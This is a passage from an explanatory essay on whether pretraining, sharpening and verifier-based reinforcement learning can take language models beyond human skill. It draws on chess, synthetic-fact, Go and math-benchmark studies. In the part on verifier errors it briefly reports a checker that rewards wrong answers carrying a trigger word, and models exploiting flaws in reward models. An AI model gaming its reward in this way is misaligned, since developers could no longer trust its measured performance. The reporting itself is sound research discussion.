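To find where the improvement came from, the researchers had the model capped at 1000 play 100 games at the lowest temperature. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature move was better by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

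The gain was concentrated in a few positions, which fits the familiar view that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes, and the sensible move gets the most.

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its data lacked diversity. They used entropy to measure how much players' moves varied in the same position, and found less variation in the datasets with higher caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a player rated 2000 with random errors added. On this view, the player rated 2000 understands things that hardly anyone rated 1500 does, so a vote among players rated 1500 can't supply that understanding.

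This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There are only three models, and variation fell as skill rose, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variation from that of skill. The entropy figures cover only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. A small network playing without a board may also be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever its training data.

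Several language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters also answered reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles better at lower temperatures. That suggests lower temperatures can remove random errors outside chess too. But the test compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training data, so it isn't evidence of transcendence.

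### Voting, specialists and combinations

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three, which it calls skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three in an artificial world where they controlled exactly what each source knew.

In the experiment, the world is a graph of facts, each linking two entities by a relation, such as a person to a country by place of birth. Abreu and colleagues took the structure from Wikidata, a public database, but invented new names for the entities so that no pretrained model could have already learned the facts. Each simulated expert has a private copy of the graph in which some facts are wrong. Each error replaces an entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts produce paragraphs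 of simple sentences from their own copies, and a single language model trains on all the paragraphs. To test the model, the researchers give it the beginning of a sentence and check whether it supplies the right entity.

**Skill denoising** is the voting effect. All the experts write about everything and make their errors independently. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. This fits the theory, because for a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 name many different wrong ones.

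**Skill selection** relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor for whom the figures are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If they write equal amounts on both subjects, an exact imitator also scores 70%. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor writes 90% of the medical text, the imitator's accuracy in each subject is

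$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

It beats both of them at temperature 1, with no sharpening. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond to every input. Zhang and colleagues noted in the paper that an imitator might do better without that assumption.

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be expert $a$'s expected score on input $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the share of the text about $x$ that comes from $a$. Transcendence requires that

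$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

The condition is that whoever is better on a topic must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the value is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It would still hold if the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote more about both, but an imitator could not beat the lawyer in that case.

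In the experiment, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of related facts and made the experts more likely to write about clusters they knew well. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph. Accuracy also rose as the experts kept more strictly to the clusters they knew well.

Selection matters because people outside a field often share the same misconception, and a plain vote then gives the wrong answer. Specialists can outweigh the misconception only if they write enough. If 5% of people know the answer to a question and the other 95% share one wrong belief, the right answer becomes the most common in the training text only if the people who know it each write, on average, more than 19 times as much about the question as the others. That is easy to believe of particle physics, where almost nobody else writes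 anything technical, but harder to believe of nutrition or investment.

**Skill generalization** covers questions that no single expert can answer. For example, one person may know who directed a film and another may know where that director was born, but nobody knows both facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and up to 80,000 two-step facts, each with both steps in the same expert's subject. They then asked it two-step questions that crossed from one expert's subject into another's.

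The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which entities and relations tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the training sentences raised this to 37%. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its errors came from combining them. When it wrote out the intermediate entity before answering, accuracy rose to over 60%. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns the problem into one of selection, because each step is now a question that some expert could have answered.

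Of the three effects, generalization most seriously challenges the idea of a ceiling, because it produces answers that none of the sources had, but it also had the weakest results. The experiments used small models in a world built from template sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a large model could do. The taxonomy also leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which is presumably what most people mean when they ask whether AI can go beyond humanity.

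### Predicting people and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, thinks pretraining can produce a model that is more than the good summary of its sources described so far. He argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever produced the text.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a line of text that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor the product, which is enormously harder if the primes are large. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records how an experiment turned out, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. Other text took someone days to write, but the model must predict each word in a single pass through its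 layers. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

Direct evidence shows that language models can predict text better than people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 was right 56%. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each were no better than average.

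The same evidence limits what the argument proves. GPT-3 predicted text far better than people do, but it was much worse than them at most tasks people wanted it to do. So a model can be superhuman at its training task while remaining well below human level at reasoning, programming or chess.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he thought the difficulty of the task was little evidence of how smart a model far from that limit would be. He compared prediction to playing rock-paper-scissors when you can see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time is not impressive.

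Christiano's more interesting question was where a model's useful thinking comes from. We could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected this to remain an open empirical question until well after AI had transformed the world.

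Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, also accepted that prediction has no human-level cap, but rejected the claim that it is harder than being human. Human brains learn partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would also require understanding everything. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison.) In practice, brains and models both have limited resources and use them where they help most. Kulveit argued that the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, while truly random errors aren't worth trying to predict.

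Kulveit's point is a problem for anyone who hopes sharpening will bring out superhuman ability. Suppose Yudkowsky is right, and a model has learned to predict a common misconception while also representing internally that it is false. Sharpening would still strengthen the misconception, as on question B, and leave the better knowledge unused. Drawing out that knowledge takes a different prompt or a different kind of reward.

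A commenter called titotal argued that a future model trained on every human chess game, with all computer games removed, would learn to play human chess and lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If the winner appears before the moves in the training data, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when told in the prompt that its side will win. The chess results from *Transcendence* fall somewhere between the two positions. The models surpassed the people they learned from, but the advantage disappeared as the players in the data improved.

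A narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument survives these objections. Pretraining keeps rewarding better predictions after a model has passed human level, so nothing in the objective stops improvement there. Predictions have also kept improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods mainly harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. It gives the average prediction penalty of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that this penalty has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. These figures cover only code and measure only prediction, so they don't show how much of the gain carries over to particular tasks.

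The argument also fits current systems less well than it fit those of 2023. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the original question had become academic by 2024, because developers now train models on synthetic data and human feedback as well as human text.

### How small improvements compound

On a long task, removing occasional errors can turn almost certain failure into a good chance of success.

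Suppose a task has $n$ steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The chance of finishing correctly is $(1-e)^n$. If three people who each make a mistake on 2% of steps worked separately and took a majority vote on every step, the error rate per step would fall to about 0.12%, provided their errors were independent of each other's. The table uses a less favourable 0.2% for the pooled model.

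| Steps in the task | One person, 2% errors | Pooled model, 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% |

The person gets each step right 98% of the time, and the model makes a tenth as many errors on the same steps. The two look similar on a 10-step task, but on a 500-step task the person succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts and the model more than once in three. The person has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, while the model has an even chance at about 346 steps, roughly ten times as many.

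Chess shows a milder form of this. An average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move is hard to notice, but the model made about 38 moves a game. The gains don't simply add up, because a later blunder can erase an earlier advantage, but if they did, they would total about 82 points. Slightly better moves could therefore produce a much higher rating.

The calculation underestimates how often people succeed. People check their work and go back when they notice a mistake, so one mistake rarely ruins 500 steps. A model that can do the same also benefits, but the gap between people and the model may be much smaller than the one in the table. The calculation's most important assumption, though, is that mistakes are independent.

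### Shared mistakes and joint work

Pooling removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so the most common answer can still be wrong. Suppose it is wrong on one step in 200. A fully sharpened model gets every other step right but fails any task that includes one of these steps, so it completes only about 61% of 100-step tasks and 8% of 500-step tasks. As on question B, trying again doesn't help.

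Success on longer tasks therefore depends more on avoiding the mistakes that nearly everyone makes. These mistakes are probably most common at the edge of human knowledge, where few people have worked on a question and those few often learned from each other. The model in *Transcendence* that couldn't surpass its 1500-rated teachers hints at this, although the cause of its failure is uncertain.

Transcendence compares the model with each expert working alone, but people don't always work alone. The 100 simulated experts could have voted and got most of the facts right without any model. The lawyer and the doctor could have referred clients to each other. Institutions already combine people's knowledge through second opinions, peer review and encyclopedias. So a model can exceed the best individual on a task, or across all tasks, without exceeding humanity as a whole. Zhang and colleagues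 say that denoising gives no evidence that a model could find new solutions that a human expert could not devise.

A panel of a hundred specialists is available for very few questions, whereas a sharpened model gives something like the panel's verdict on any question in seconds. The model may therefore do much better than people actually would if they spent an afternoon on a particular problem, even though it contains nothing that a well-organised group couldn't have worked out.

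The distinction between individual and collective ability is less clear for combinations of facts. Any two experts in Abreu and colleagues' world could have answered a question that combined their subjects, if they had thought to talk. But 5,000 subjects make about 12.5 million pairs, and no group of people will arrange that many conversations.

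## The case that verifiers add information people did not supply

Most people make the same mistake on question B, so neither pooling nor sharpening helps with it. An outside check can help, because if a program can tell whether an answer is right, it doesn't matter how many people believed a wrong one.

### Why a verdict escapes the theorem

The data-processing inequality applies to whatever a computer produces from human data alone, and an outside verdict is an extra input. The earlier witness is right about a coin toss 90% of the time. Suppose we guess the result in the witness's note, and someone who can see the coin tells us whether the guess is right. We then know the result for certain. Of the one bit needed to identify the result, the note supplied 0.53 and the verdict supplied 0.47.

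More generally, let $W$ be the facts, $Y$ the model's answer and $V$ the verdict on it. Then

$$I(Y,V;W) = I(Y;W) + I(V;W \mid Y)$$

The first term on the right still can't exceed the information in the human data. The second term is the information about the facts that the verdict adds to the answer, and the theorem doesn't limit it in this way.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a result that gives a simple test for whether a verifier contributes anything. Imagine replacing the answer key with a different one, even one that marks wrong answers as right. If no step of training consults the key, the swap makes no difference to the trained model. Sharpening is like this, so nothing in the key can have reached the model. With RLVR, a different key would produce a different model. Some information can also get in after training, when developers choose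 the best of several trained models by their scores. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among $N$ models conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or three bits for eight models. (Three bits can matter a lot, since one is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.)

They also compared real verdicts with random ones. At the end of its main pretraining stage, the open model OLMo-2 7B solved 2.5% of a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, while rewarding answers at random raised it by only 4.3. But after the model had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more task-focused text, random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average, mainly because four of the eight runs improved dramatically. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so a higher score after RLVR doesn't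 prove that the verifier added information. Some of the gain may come from the model making better use of what it already had.

In mathematics, the axioms already determine the answer. A proof checker therefore adds information only for a reasoner that can't work the answer out, which includes every real model.

### From the likeliest answer to the right one

Reinforcement learning with an outside reward often uses the same KL penalty as sharpening does. For a single prompt, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

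$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The solution has the same form as it does for a self-reward:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{p_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms containing $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancel and leave

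$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best solution is $\pi = p_\beta$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

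Now let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be the base model's probability of answering correctly. The trained model's probability of answering correctly is

$$\frac{s\, e^{1/\beta}}{s\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this approaches 1. Since all correct answers get the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, the odds between them don't change. The limit is therefore the base model's distribution conditioned on being correct, which is $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)/s$ for each correct answer and zero for every wrong one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes this as filtering, and $s$ is the share of the base model's answers that pass the filter.

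With a verifier, the base model's probabilities serve only as starting weights. In sharpening, they also serve as the reward, so answers that were already probable gain probability and all others lose it. The difference is large on question B.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Right answer after sharpening | Right answer with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.23 |
| 1/3 | 0.0008 | 0.69 |
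| 1/10 | 0.000000003 | 0.9996 |

Sharpening a model before checking its answers can greatly increase the number of checks needed to find the right one. A developer who checks the base model's answers to question B one at a time will find the right one after 10 samples on average. If the developer first sharpens the model by squaring its probabilities, the average rises to 40 samples, and after a second squaring it rises to about 1,300.

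Real training doesn't reach the ideal limit. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that without the KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer. A small penalty favours variety in principle, but a real network can't match the ideal distribution exactly, so a slightly higher pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. In a toy example with three correct answers, Dymetman compares a model that is right 93% of the time and roughly keeps the base model's mix of answers with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is small enough, the second model scores higher on the training objective.

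### How much one verdict can teach

If an answer passes with probability $p$, the average information in the verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to argue for training on problems that the model solves about half the time, where each verdict carries about one bit. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. Getting one success takes about 1,000 checks on average, which together yield about 11 bits. The success provides about 10 of those bits, and each failure provides about 0.0014.

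This seems inefficient compared with pretraining. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits from a token early in pretraining, and a few bits later. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before receiving one verdict. Yet *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning has kept working much better than such bit counts would predict.

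Part of the explanation may be that the bits are about different things. Much of what a model learns from a token concerns word choice and style, and on question B it mostly learns from the training text how popular the misconception is. Ten bits about which answer is right can be far more useful than bits of that kind.

Human text and a verifier's verdicts can also complement each other. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, proves that if all $2^k$ possible answers are equally likely, guaranteeing success takes $2^k - 1$ checks. Each well-chosen bit of information from elsewhere halves the number of candidates. Suppose a problem has about a trillion possible answers (40 bits), which is too many to check. If a model has learned enough from human text to narrow them down to about 1,000, a verifier can find the right one with about 1,000 checks. People supplied 30 of the 40 bits,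 but nobody knew the answer until the verifier supplied the other 10.

Even occasional checks can make a large difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Several of them examine models that learn from their own majority answers, a method that usually breaks down in long runs. In one study, developers rewarded the majority answer only if it passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. One model then averaged 35.4% across nine tests, almost the same as when it trained on the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the breakdown, but only when the developers chose those problems deliberately.

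### What rare answers cost

A defender of the ceiling can accept all this and still object that a verifier only selects among answers the model produces, and an answer with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ samples to find on average. The formula for the optimum supports the objection, because it multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by some factor. The earlier 1,000-token proof, with a probability of $10^{-301}$, will never come up. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. When Mao and colleagues trained a very early OLMo-2 checkpoint that could hardly solve any of the arithmetic problems, even correct rewards raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

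The objection is sound for a fixed model that attempts a whole problem at once, but one way to reduce the number of attempts needed is to train on easier problems first. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so this may make correct answers to harder ones more likely.

The other is to check the parts of an answer separately. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It will produce the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If a proof checker can test each step before the model goes on to the next, about 100 attempts at single steps are enough. Sharpening can't reduce the number of attempts this way when the right step isn't the most likely one. But step-by-step checking only works if someone, or the model, finds a way to divide the proof into steps that a program can check separately. The proof checker also doesn't help find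 which steps to try.

### Sharpening and task rewards in the same experiment

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the two kinds of reward with the same reinforcement learning procedure. The reward was the log-probability that the original model gave to the answer in the sharpening runs, and whether the final answer was correct in the task-reward runs. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems and tested them on other problems. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

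| Model and test | Before training | Task reward, final | Sharpening, final | Sharpening, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | 38.2 | 51.5 | 1.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 19.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 12.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 32.2 | 19.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 13.6 |

Task rewards improved every score. Sharpening helped at first and then did serious damage, so it was useful only if the researchers stopped it at the right time. Mittal and colleagues argue that sharpening's target is bad, because the most probable answers tend to be very short. The sharpening reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so training was finding more probable answers, but they were worse.

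Much of the collapse comes from this preference for short answers, not from popular misconceptions. When the researchers scored all answers over the same fixed number of tokens, Qwen2.5-3B got 60.0% on Math-500 after sharpening and Llama got 44.5%. With task rewards, they got 65.8% and 50.6% under the same conditions. The remaining gap of about six points is probably a fairer measure of what knowing the right answers added.

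Some versions of sharpening did well without training. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers as the model writes, brought Qwen2.5-3B to 69.2% on Math-500, better than task rewards did. On the much harder AIME and HMMT competition problems, it helped little or not at all. One would expect this if a model's most likely answer is usually right on easy problems and often wrong on hard ones, although each competition has only 30 problems.

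Mittal and colleagues also varied the weight of the task reward relative to the KL penalty. Qwen3-4B scored 29.5% on AIME 2024 with no task reward, 36.9% with a moderate weight and 45.3% with a heavy one. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers caused the improvement, but it isn't evidence about human-level ceilings, since people already knew the answers to all the training problems.

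### Where verdicts come from

A verifier can add information that people did not supply only if it can judge answers that nobody knows yet. An answer key can't do this because its verdicts come from whoever wrote it, though a model trained with one can still learn methods that work on new problems.

The rules of a game such as chess or Go determine who won. People wrote the rules, but the result is correct even if they don't know how to play well. Similarly, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules, so it can confirm a proof of something that no mathematician has managed to prove. People still have to state the problem properly. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five collections of formal problems, including flaws that made a problem trivial or impossible to prove.

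Tests of computer programs depend more on people. Running a program gives a result that nobody has to predict, but someone has to decide what to test. When researchers expanded the tests for a well-known set of programming problems 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker looked for software patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

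Reward models reintroduce human limits most directly. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers in place of those people. If most of them believe the misconception in question B, the reward model will probably score it higher too, and training will make it more common, just as sharpening does. People also disagree about which answer is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

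Using experts as judges raises this limit, possibly above what the experts could do themselves. A mathematician may recognise a beautiful proof they would never have found. A reward model's ceiling is therefore closer to what people can recognise than to what they can produce. But a correct answer that looks wrong to every expert will still get a low score.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 0.1% of the time, and a verifier passes every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the verifier passes all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the 1,099 answers it accepts are correct.

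Training on the accepted answers would still raise the model's accuracy from 0.1% to 9%. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as the first, which brings accuracy to about 91%, and a third round brings it to 99.9%. But if the verifier always passes the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 9% however many more rounds are run.

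The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model, however, failed with only 30% reversed. In another experiment, the checker passed wrong answers if they contained a certain trigger word. The model trained with it ended up with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker.

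Rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, getting an accepted answer takes twice as many samples on average.

A verifier has to pass fewer wrong answers when right answers are rarer. For at least half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier's false-pass rate can be no higher than the rate at which the model produces right answers. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, a verifier that passes one wrong answer in a thousand will accept about a thousand wrong answers for every right one. Answers that go beyond human knowledge are likely to be rare too, at least at first. On one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers, whereas a language model acting as judge passed about a third of them. The case that verifiers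 can help models surpass people is therefore much stronger for games and formal proofs than for tasks that a model has to judge.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, exceeded human ability at the board game Go without learning from human games. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained on human experts' moves before it played against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. A neural network evaluated positions, and a search program used it to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have alone. The network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. This improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017),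 AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training and also came up with new moves.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go by training on games against itself, with no knowledge of good play from people. This refutes the broad idea that a program trained on its own output can't surpass people. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that sharpening has a ceiling, because the rules of Go, rather than the network, determined who won each game.

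Self-play also largely avoids the problem of rare successes. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, so the result of each game still provides about one bit of information. A language model working on a fixed set of hard problems has no opponent that matches its level. Go is also unusually convenient because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine who won.

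Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out more general conditions for learning in a closed system, which receives no new data from outside. An observer judges how well the system is doing but can't intervene. Schaul argues that a program in such a system can master any skill under three conditions:

- The feedback is informative and stays in line with what the observer wants.
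- The program's experience covers a broad enough range of possibilities.
- The program has enough capacity and computing power.

AlphaGo Zero met all three conditions. Sharpening fails the first on questions like B, because the feedback favours the misconception. Schaul thinks that reward models trained on human preferences also fall short in the long run, because they are unreliable on unfamiliar material and a program can learn to exploit their mistakes. The second condition is close to the ceiling side's objection about rare answers. Schaul notes that even feedback that never ranks a worse answer above a better one doesn't guarantee that the program will ever find the better one.

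To illustrate how a closed system might keep improving, Schaul imagines a program that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that was still open in 2024. The program earns a point each time Lean accepts a new proof of a statement from a list of theorems and conjectures. It can also propose smaller results, prove them, and add them to a library for use in later proofs, until the Riemann hypothesis is within reach. The thought experiment assumes that the program will keep finding useful smaller results to prove. Lean solves most of the feedback problem, but coverage depends on whether training leads a model to correct answers that it would almost never have given before.

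## Whether self-training stays within the base model's reach

Self-training clearly makes models more reliable on questions they could already answer some of the time. The dispute is about questions the base model fails in all $k$ attempts, though it might answer them with more. This comparison is with the base model rather than people, so it affects a human-level ceiling indirectly. If self-training can't take a model beyond the base model's practical reach, any ceiling implied by that reach will hold.

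The choice of $k$ matters a lot. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the results of sampling 1,024 answers from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model, to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of the highest success rate per attempt that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after that many attempts without a success.

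| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Highest plausible success rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 95% |
| 4 | 32% | 53% |
| 16 | 51% | 17% |
| 64 | 66% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 76% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 0.3% |

About half of the problems look out of reach with 16 attempts per problem, but only three do with 1,024. The same model eventually answered every question correctly in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, each question has four options, so random guessing would find about 99% of the answers with 16 attempts per question.

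### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that training stays within the base model's reach. They compared models before and after RLVR as the number of attempts, $k$, increased. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew, and sometimes overtook them. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe this as shrinking the set of problems a model can solve. Sharpening had the same effect on questions A and B. It nearly doubled the score on a single attempt but left the model very unlikely to solve question B even in 50 attempts.

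Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern question by question. Most of the RLVR models they compared were trained from a model that had already had some training beyond the base model, so "starting model" is more accurate than "base model" here. They gave the starting model and the RLVR model 4,096 or 8,192 attempts each at every mathematics problem, 1,024 to 16,384 at every logic puzzle, and 1,024 or 2,048 at every other question. The last row of the table covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts.

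| Model after RLVR | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, including ProRL, which was trained for unusually long with methods designed to keep it exploring. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If we sampled the same model twice, it would solve some difficult questions in one set of attempts and not the other. On average, this would produce as many gains as losses, so chance could easily explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it can't explain 175 against 48.

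The totals do not show how much more reliable ProRL was than its starting model. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on 96% of questions in one attempt and its starting model on 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL succeeded on 28% of questions in one attempt and the starting model on 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, however, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show.

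Lucky guesses weaken part of this evidence. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93% of AIME 2024 and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83%, a difference of three problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would probably solve all 30 problems with that many attempts. RLVR makes a model's final answers less varied, so the model gets fewer lucky hits. This objection is much weaker for code, because programs seldom pass a set of tests by accident, and Wu and colleagues found the same broad pattern there.

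They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict worked solutions. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned copy solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six tests, while the DAPO copy solved fewer than the starting model on four. On the Minerva test, the DAPO copy scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned copy. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy scored 55%, the starting model 63% and the fine-tuned copy 67%.

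So a model can gain accuracy without a net loss of reach. But training on worked solutions exposes the model to steps it might never have written, whereas DAPO trains it only on its own attempts and whether they succeeded.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to study a 1.5-billion-parameter model. RLVR mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. Strengthening those features in the model without RLVR raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RLVR. The share of answers that were correct in any format changed much less.

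Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. This was a weak test, because "wrong before" meant only that the model's greedy answer was wrong, and the original model was right on 23.5% of its attempts at these problems. When they continued an RLVR run for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, so the early changes in formatting weren't the whole effect.

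### Sampling from a sharpened base model

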